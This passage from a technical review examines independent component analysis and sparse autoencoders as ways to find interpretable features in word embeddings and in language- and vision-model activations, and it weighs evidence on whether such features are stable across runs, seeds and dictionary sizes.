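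A latent that can combine projections is more flexible than one that cannot, so its better reconstruction is not in itself evidence of curves. Some of the shapes were not curves. For example, a latent for references to the United States contained separate clusters for the parts of the abbreviation "U.S.", much like the seven weekday clusters. Both papers leave to future work any test of whether moving an activation along one of these surfaces changes the model's output as expected.

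## ICA on language-model activations

ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it cannot tile a curve with dozens of components as a sparse autoencoder can. It also takes less computation than a sparse autoencoder and has no sparsity penalty to tune. Researchers tried ICA on word embeddings before they applied it to the activations of large language models. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, and a model learns it from the words that occur nearby.

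### Axes in word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on the embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages. Many components had a recognisable theme. In one set of English embeddings, for example, "ferrari" scored high on a component for cars and on another for Italian things. The researchers used translated words to pair components between languages, and the components for first names, ships, plants and meals matched across all seven. Many components also matched between word embeddings, the language model BERT and five image models.

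Agreement between separately trained models is better evidence than a repeated fit to the same data, but the agreement here was far from complete. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched components to translate English words into five other languages, the top-ranked translation was correct 19 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for PCA and about 85 percent for methods that learn from translation pairs. They then applied a random linear transformation to each language's embeddings. ICA's accuracy stayed at 19 percent, while that of a supervised method that can only rotate the data fell from 85 to 19 percent. ICA is hardly affected because whitening undoes the transformation up to a rotation.

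Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, checked how reproducible the components are. They ran ICA ten times on the same 300-dimensional embeddings and grouped similar components from different runs. Of 300 groups per language, 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese passed their threshold for reproducibility, so most components depended noticeably on the random start. They also found 47 sets of matching components across the languages, 26 of which included all three.

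Five people fluent in all three languages then judged whether the matched components were similar. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.36. Kappa measures how much the judges agreed with one another, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that the components agree fairly well with human judgement.

Results have also varied between models and datasets. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) describes a component for grammar in Llama 3 70B, but warns that ICA returns components that are pure noise if there are fewer sources than dimensions. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) labelled components of text embeddings using the words that scored highest and lowest on each, but on some datasets these words formed no clear category.

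### The dependence that remains

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured how far such components are from independent. For each pair of standardised components they computed

$$\mathbb{E}[y_i^2\,y_j^2],$$

which is the covariance of the squares plus one. It equals 1 if the components are independent. In 300-dimensional English embeddings, it was 1.93 for a component about food and one about beer, and 2.32 for one about DNA and one about acids. For the food component and one about statesmen and astronomers, it was 0.99.

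A single fluctuating scale shared by all components would give every pair the same value, so it cannot explain this pattern. The dependence comes from words that belong to both themes in a pair. "Ribose" and "deoxyribose" contribute most to the DNA and acid pair, and "Demeter" and "Hephaestus" contribute most to the Greece and gods pair.

Oyama and colleagues tested whether components with stronger dependence are also closer in meaning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the top words of 100 components and asked, for each one, which of two other components was more closely related. The model picked the component with the strongest dependence 69 percent of the time and a random component with weak dependence 27 percent of the time. When the fifth most dependent component replaced the most dependent one, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 percent.

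The remaining dependence therefore contains information about meaning that no single component has, and it suggests how the ICA model fails. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that components tend to have a clear meaning only at one end. If words at that end of the DNA component also tend to be at the meaningful end of the acid component, even pairwise mean independence fails.

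One component in Oyama and colleagues' set mainly tracked word frequency rather than meaning, and its top words included "and", "was" and "in".

### Fitting ICA to a language model

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They reasoned that a useful feature should respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest, which makes its distribution non-Gaussian. For each layer, they collected a million activations from ordinary text, divided each activation by its norm, centred and whitened the result, and ran FastICA with the log-cosh contrast.

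FastICA updates its directions repeatedly and normally stops when every one of them has almost stopped moving. On language models, a few directions often keep moving long after the rest have settled. Liu and Han therefore added a fallback rule that accepts a layer if 95 percent of its components have settled. If even that fails, they halve the number of components and try again. Here is how many of GPT-2's 12 layers they could accept with the full 768 components:

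| Activations used | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Under the strict rule, the normalised data gave the best results with only 1,000 activations. With 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, noise alone can produce strongly non-Gaussian directions, so convergence is not evidence that a component is real.

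The fallback rule can leave up to 38 of GPT-2's 768 components unsettled. FastICA keeps its directions perpendicular after whitening, so if the other 730 stay fixed, these 38 can only rotate among themselves. The fit then determines the subspace they span but not the axes within it, as with the three clusters. Liu and Han keep the unsettled components but flag them as unstable.

Halving the number of components can lose features instead. FastICA normally reduces the dimension by keeping the principal components with the most variance, so the reduced fit would miss any feature in the discarded directions.

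Later releases of the fitted components report a fixed number of iterations instead. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists all 768 components for every layer after 20 iterations, and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists all 2,304 after 50. The original GPT-2 fits to a million normalised activations averaged about 228 iterations per layer, so some of the released components may not have converged.

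### What normalisation changes

Dividing activations by their lengths makes FastICA more stable because a few tokens have extremely long activations that would otherwise dominate the fit. But it also makes independent sources dependent, and the normalised data are no longer a linear mixture of the original sources. Suppose two independent sources lie along perpendicular axes. The activation $(3, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, while $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first source had the same strength in both, but its normalised value depends on the second. The effect is small if many sources of similar size contribute to the length, and large if a few dominate it.

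One argument for normalising is that it removes a scale that all the sources share, much as radial Gaussianization does for image patches. Another is that language models rescale activations in a similar way before most of their computations, so the normalised data may be closer to what later layers use.

Normalisation also affects the kurtosis results. In all three models, excess kurtosis was highest for ICA directions, lower for the atoms of public SAEs, and lowest for random directions. The random directions were close to Gaussian, as one would expect from the Diaconis–Freedman theorem for activations of equal length, so their kurtosis is easy to exceed.

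ICA's advantage over SAEs is also unsurprising, since ICA selects its directions for being non-Gaussian. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. For ICA, Liu and Han used the directions that compute each component's score, but for SAEs they used the decoder's atoms, which reconstruct the activation. Projecting onto an atom also picks up other features that point in similar directions, and this mixing usually makes the distribution more Gaussian. SAE atoms are still clearly non-Gaussian, which is more informative than ICA's advantage because SAE training does not aim for non-Gaussianity.

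A matched-noise test would probably rule out sampling noise as the explanation for most components. In a million samples of 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, a direction pointing at one sample has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6. Liu and Han sampled 50 GPT-2 components for inspection, and 49 had an excess kurtosis of 3 or more.

### High kurtosis and narrow patterns

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. For the tokens on which a component scored highest, they tested stretches of up to 11 tokens and found the shortest that still put the component among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

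| Model | Label | Tokens needed (average) | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| GPT-2 | Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | Repetition of an earlier section header | 7.7 | 23 |
| Gemma | Immigration policy | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemma | Something happened at a stated time | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen | Memorised string in code | 11 or more | 184 |

Part of the reason may be how often each pattern occurs. If a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on for a share $p$ of tokens, its values form two clusters with no spread, and the formula for two clusters reduces to an excess kurtosis of

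$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6.$$

The excess kurtosis of a binary feature is 328 if it is on for 0.3 percent of tokens and 5.1 if it is on for 10 percent. Single words are usually rare, whereas a genre or topic can cover long stretches of text. A search for high kurtosis therefore favours narrow token patterns, and a broad feature that is important in the model may not stand out. The log-cosh contrast has a similar bias, although it gives less weight to extreme values.

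### Labels for 150 components

To find out whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han sampled 50 from each model, excluding those that had not settled. An expert proposed a label for the stronger side of each component, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. The expert revised each label until it passed this test. For example, the component for "after" scored −22.4 in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and only −1.0 when "when" replaced "after". The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a large negative score means strong activation.

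Of the 150 components, 127 got a high-confidence label, 8 a medium and 7 a low one, and 8 remained unclear. About two thirds responded mainly to particular words, letters or short phrases. The others responded to things like sentence structure, topic or the repetition of earlier text.

The labels fit the idea that non-Gaussian directions are easier to interpret. Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with one of the 127 labelled with high confidence.

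A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 components and judged 121 labels supported, six partly supported and none wrong. This check is useful, but the second expert knew the original labels and could refine them. The experts also did not label principal components, random directions or SAE atoms by the same procedure for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to ICA rather than to the experts' persistence.

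Liu and Han also followed single components through a text. One GPT-2 component stayed close to zero in a sentence about a library, but in a sentence about a bank it was active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The strongest SAE atoms in the bank sentence mostly peaked on one token or a short span. This comparison uses a single sentence, so it does not show how common the difference is.

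### Probes, interventions and SAE atoms

Liu and Han tested how useful ICA components are with two measures from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a category, such as world news, from only a few components. ICA performed about as well as public SAEs with much larger dictionaries. It did better than PCA and ITDA, a form of sparse coding that takes less compute.

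The other test removes the components most associated with a category and measures whether the classifier for that category gets worse while classifiers for other categories do not. ICA did better than SAEs when the researchers removed a small or moderate number of components, but SAEs caught up and sometimes did better when they removed more. The project's page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, explains that 500 components make up much of the ICA basis, so removing them increases the side effects. A large SAE may split one category across many narrow atoms, so removing a few of them has little effect. ICA's advantage may therefore depend partly on dictionary size.

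Both tests measure what classifiers can extract from an activation, so they show that the components contain useful information but not that the language model uses those directions. Liu and Han also caution that the removal test can be sensitive to its settings.

A direct comparison with SAEs paired each ICA component with its closest SAE atom. Among the 50 sampled GPT-2 components, the median absolute cosine similarity with the closest atom was 0.44, and the values for Gemma and Qwen were nearly the same. The closest of 30,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15, so the overlap is partial but well above chance. The "after" component was the median case in GPT-2, and its closest atom was the most active one on the component's top example, so even a moderate similarity can reflect the same feature.

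At the low end, a GPT-2 component for "water" had a similarity of only 0.10 with its closest SAE atom, which was inactive on the component's top example. The experts had still labelled the component with high confidence. A poor match is not evidence that a component is meaningless, especially since SAE atoms vary between training runs.

### Clear labels from mixed components

None of these tests measures whether the components are independent. Oyama and colleagues measured this for word embeddings and found that the components were not independent. More fundamentally, it is doubtful that each component is a source, because a language model probably has more features than dimensions, and ICA cannot separate them all.

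If $N$ uncorrelated features share $d$ dimensions, the best linear estimate of a feature has a squared correlation with it of $d/N$ on average. With four times as many features as dimensions, this is 0.25, so a typical component has a correlation of at most about 0.5 with its feature. At that correlation, three quarters of the component's variance comes from other features.

Such a component can still look almost perfect to an annotator. When a feature that is on for 0.3 percent of tokens is active, it is 18 standard deviations above its mean. The component then rises by about 9 standard deviations, while the other features, if there are many with similar weights, contribute noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. Almost all of the highest-scoring tokens would contain the feature, and test sentences written to switch it on and off would change the component's score as expected. The label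 would be correct for the component's extreme values but would leave most of its ordinary variation unexplained. Liu and Han's experts looked at mid-range scores only when the pattern was ambiguous.

### Image tokens

ICA has the same strengths and weaknesses on models that process images. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models that convert an image into a few hundred tokens and process those tokens like words. They used 740 photographs and mainly fitted 740 components per layer. Some components responded to objects such as zebras or broccoli, and others to a position in the image, which is hard to express as a word. Components for objects became less common from the early to the middle layers, then more common in two of the models. In the third, Qwen3-VL-8B, components for position became much more common in the deeper layers.

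Kitano and colleagues counted a component as object-selective if most of its 100 highest-scoring tokens showed the same kind of object. The tokens could all come from one photograph. Tokens from one photograph are not independent samples, and there were as many components as photographs, so a component could qualify by scoring high only on tokens from one large picture of a zebra. Such a component would resemble the bumps that Särelä and Vigário found in brain recordings. However, the examples that Kitano and colleagues show span several images, and fits with only 74 components showed the same trends across layers in Qwen.

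Those trends also held across five random seeds, although individual components may differ between fits. The share of components that respond to objects or positions may therefore be more reliable than any particular component.

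## Whether recovered features are canonical

The easiest way to test whether a feature is canonical is to run the fit again, but a feature that appears in every run could still be wrong.

### Repeated ICA runs

Himberg and Hyvärinen's *Icasso* describes software that runs FastICA many times and compares the results. Each run starts from a new random point, uses a resampled version of the data, or does both. New starting points reveal local optima, while resampling shows how much the components depend on the particular samples. The software resamples by bootstrap, drawing a dataset of the same size from the original samples with replacement.

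Icasso pools the components from all runs and measures the similarity of two components by their absolute correlation. It then builds clusters by repeatedly merging the two groups with the highest average similarity. A cluster's score is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components. If a component is identical in every run and uncorrelated with the rest, its cluster scores 1.

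Himberg and Hyvärinen ran ICA fifteen times on two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG) data from 122 sensors, reduced to 20 principal components. They grouped the resulting 300 components into 20 clusters. The three most reliable clusters corresponded to two kinds of eye movement and the heartbeat. The fourth had no known explanation, although it stayed in the top four whenever they repeated the procedure. The seventh corresponded to a digital watch. According to SciCrunch, a catalogue of research tools, later tests on MEG and fMRI data also found both expected components and reliable ones with no obvious interpretation.

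Clusters can score fairly high even when the choice of axes is arbitrary. Suppose 18 of 20 components recur perfectly, while the other two span a plane in which every rotation is equally good. Each run returns a random perpendicular pair from that plane. If the clustering splits the plane's directions into two ranges of 90 degrees, the average absolute correlation within a range is $8/\pi^2 = 0.81$. The average similarity to all other components is 0.02, so both clusters score about 0.79.

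Himberg and Hyvärinen warn that when the ICA model is false, the contrast function may have many equally good optima, and the components are then "simply not well-defined".

### Resampling and arbitrary axes

To tell an arbitrary rotation within a plane from a component that is unreliable in every direction, an analyst can look at the angles between fits. Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues, in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, first separate the data, then resample the separated outputs, whiten them and run ICA again. If the first answer was stable, the new rotation is close to no rotation at all. They describe it by one angle $\alpha_{ij}$ for each pair of components and define the uncertainty of component $i$ as

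$$U_i = \max_j \mathrm{Var}(\alpha_{ij}).$$

If two components can rotate freely into each other but not into the rest, only the angle between them varies widely. The data then determine their plane but not the axes within it, as with kurtosis and the three equal clusters. In *A resampling approach to estimate the stability*, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues extend the method to such multidimensional components.

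One test used a mixture of two channels of Gaussian noise, two audio signals and one channel of uniform noise. JADE gave reliable results for the audio and the uniform noise but not for the Gaussian pair, as Comon's theorem predicts. TDSEP, which uses correlations between samples at different times, was reliable only for the audio. The uniform noise was a real source, but it had no structure in time for TDSEP to use. Instability under one method is therefore not evidence that a source is absent. For the audio, TDSEP's directions were wrong by less than 0.01 degrees and JADE's by about 8 degrees.

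In a half-hour MEG recording of a person who heard alternating periods of music and silence, none of JADE's 23 components was reliable. TDSEP found three reliable components: a slow drift, a measurement artefact and a signal that followed the music with a correlation of 0.7. The JADE component that best matched the music had a correlation of only about 0.3. The fit did not use the timing of the music, so the 0.7 correlation is better evidence for the TDSEP component than its stability is.

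Neither test can detect an error that recurs in every run. On the transmitter data, ICA with the $-\log\cosh$ contrast would return the sum and the difference every time, and both would get a perfect score.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs repeatedly, changing only the random seed. They paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

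Separate training runs shared only 30 percent of their atoms for SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on the small language model Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35 percent of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

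ReLU SAEs with a penalty on coefficient size shared more atoms between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90 percent of atoms shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE objective.

Unshared atoms had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognise.

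The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so atoms from two runs can match even when the data do not determine their direction. For example, three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct a circle exactly at any rotation. If one run's atoms are rotated 60 degrees from the other's, their similarity is 0.5 and none counts as shared, although both sets span the same plane. If the rotation is random, the atoms fall within 46 degrees of each other about 76 percent of the time, and all three count as shared. Four evenly spaced atoms would always match. An overlap figure can therefore underestimate or overestimate how many features are canonical.

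### Reproducible subspaces

To find out what the unstable atoms represent, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. For each atom in one run, they measured how often another run contained an atom with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called an atom stable if this happened in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it happened in at most 5 percent. They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 atoms:

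| SAE type | Active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. More training made TopK SAEs more stable, but the improvement leveled off, and about 8 percent of their atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

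Stable atoms carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable atoms and sets of four times as many unstable atoms. Unstable atoms were active less often, on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable atoms, but the larger sets more than made up for this difference. Removing unstable atoms still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Automatic descriptions of unstable atoms also tended to mention fragments of words. "Substring" appeared in 39 percent of them and in 11 percent of the descriptions of stable atoms.

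Although the unstable atoms differed between runs, they tended to lie in the same part of activation space. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable atoms from their directions worked almost as well on another run. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also explained the unstable atoms of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs learn different axes within a shared subspace, and they built a synthetic model to test whether this could produce such a pattern. Of the model's 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 point in general directions and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features, each with a strength of one. The SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Atoms for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even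 though the subspaces these atoms spanned overlapped more than chance would explain.

Free rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation, because four evenly spread atoms there would always match at this threshold. The atoms must have been few, bunched together or partly outside the plane. The data contain more information about the 20 features than the SAEs extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points with exactly one active unstable atom and subtracted every other atom's contribution. The remainders clustered around the true features in the plane, and the cluster centres matched them much better than the SAE's atoms had. This method requires knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that an unstable atom can belong to a real subspace that also contains recoverable features.

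The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than the plane in the synthetic model. The unstable atoms have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or about 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions. The stable atoms occupy about 80 percent. Two random subspaces of 500 dimensions would overlap a great deal, so the agreement between runs does not identify any small group of atoms that belong together. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports one mechanism for instability but does not prove that it accounts for every unstable atom.

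### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every seed gave the same atoms, a different dictionary size could give different ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by "stitching", inserting atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an inserted atom lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information that the atom carries. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched SAE includes it twice, so the new atom has to replace the old ones.

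In GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 atoms had an atom for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest atoms in an SAE with 768 atoms had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's when the "make sure" atom was active, and 0.48 higher at other times. Of the 1,536 atoms, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary. Small SAEs therefore miss some features, as well as merging several into one.

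To find out whether the atoms of large SAEs have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on those atoms. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 atoms using a dictionary of 2,304 elements, with about four active for each atom. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The language model GPT-4o mini then read descriptions of an atom's parts and tried to pick the original atom from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

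A meta-SAE is also a sparse coding method, so it would return parts for any set of directions. Its parts explained only 55 percent of the variance of the atoms, so the Einstein atom may also contain something specific to Einstein. The parts' resemblance to the atoms of ordinary SAEs of a similar size is more informative. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar ordinary atom and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many atoms in the large SAE therefore partly combine directions that a smaller SAE treats as separate features.

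### Stability by constraint

Some methods make dictionaries more repeatable by restricting the atoms they can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of points would be too slow, so they first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres $C$. The dictionary is then

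$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $\Lambda$ allows small departures from the averages. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for an archetypal SAE. Both explained about 89 percent of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with archetypal SAEs on language-model activations.

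A constraint can make features stable across runs without providing any evidence about them. In the extreme case, if every run used the same fixed list of random directions, the stability would be 1. In a milder case, Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had started all the SAEs in one public collection from the same random seed, which may explain why other researchers found matching atoms in neighbouring layers.

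A similar effect could have raised the archetypal SAEs' score. In the published code, each atom starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share their centres start from the same dictionary. The atoms are also less spread out. The strongest direction holds about 17 percent of their total squared length, compared with 0.7 percent for TopK, which makes even unrelated atoms more similar. A stricter test would compute new cluster centres from fresh data for each run and start the weights at random.

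Fel and colleagues also report two checks that do not depend on repeatability. The first compares atoms with the directions an image classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class direction and its closest atom rose from 0.17 for TopK to as much as 0.56 in one model, and from 0.29 to 0.50 in another.

The second check used collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. The researchers measured how accurately the best single atom showed whether a given object was present. Archetypal SAEs scored about 0.95, while TopK SAEs scored 0.81 to 0.83, roughly the same as ICA. An atom that was never active would score 0.56 with nine objects and 0.80 with 20, so the archetypal SAEs' advantage is substantial. These results are better evidence than the stability score that the constraint helps.

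### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often score atoms by how accurately a language model can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested whether a good score means an atom reflects something the network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. Some of these random versions kept the trained token embeddings, and others randomised those too.

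Descriptions of atoms were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Accuracy fell close to chance in a control condition where each occurrence of a token received new random numbers, so the same token had no consistent representation. This is likely because even a random network passes on information about which token it received, and an SAE can find it.

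In the trained networks, however, atoms responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random networks they mostly stayed specific to one or a few tokens. An atom from a random network may correspond to something real in the text, such as a word it correctly detects, but it cannot be something the network learned to compute.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable atoms was far lower than with a trained GPT-2, although many atoms still had good descriptions. Stability can therefore catch some failures that automatic descriptions miss.

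### Random atoms and interventions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder's atoms stay fixed at random directions while the encoder learns as usual. In another, called "soft-frozen", each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for recognising a category from a single atom, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

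The paper also tests interventions by replacing some of the SAE coefficients of the activation for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. Soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72.

Soft-frozen atoms start in random directions but can still move a long way toward a feature. For any given feature, the closest of the 73,728 random starting directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.09. Turning that atom as far as the rule allows raises the similarity to about 0.67, almost enough to count as a match between seeds. With completely fixed atoms, the intervention score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and one type of SAE explained 58 percent of the variance instead of 85 percent. Learning the directions therefore helps, but a high score on these tests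 is not enough to show that an SAE has found the right ones.

The intervention test is easy to pass because it trains a mask to choose which coefficients to swap, and with tens of thousands of atoms, many different sets can add up to the required change. Controls make an intervention more informative about a particular direction. In the work on absorption, the "short" atom no longer had a significant effect on spelling after the "starts with S" direction was removed from it. For the weekdays, Engels and colleagues changed only the position within the circle's plane and set everything outside it to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Controls like these can show which direction or subspace the network uses, even if the atoms that span it vary between runs.

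### Usefulness without uniqueness

For many purposes, a feature does not have to be canonical. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. Someone who wants to remove eye blinks from a brain recording only has to identify the blinks correctly, because the axes ICA finds for the other components don't affect the cleaned recording.

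Gerasimov and colleagues' results support this view. They pooled atoms from many runs, formed a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE and had fewer unstable atoms, but it was not much more useful. Its accuracy at recognising a category from one atom rose from 0.656 to 0.673, while its score for removing a category without affecting others fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

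The pragmatic argument works when the task has its own measure of success, such as a cleaner recording or a more accurate classifier. It is weaker when the goal is a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that such a list could help verify that a model will never lie, but a check based on one SAE could miss a relevant feature that an SAE trained with another seed would have found.
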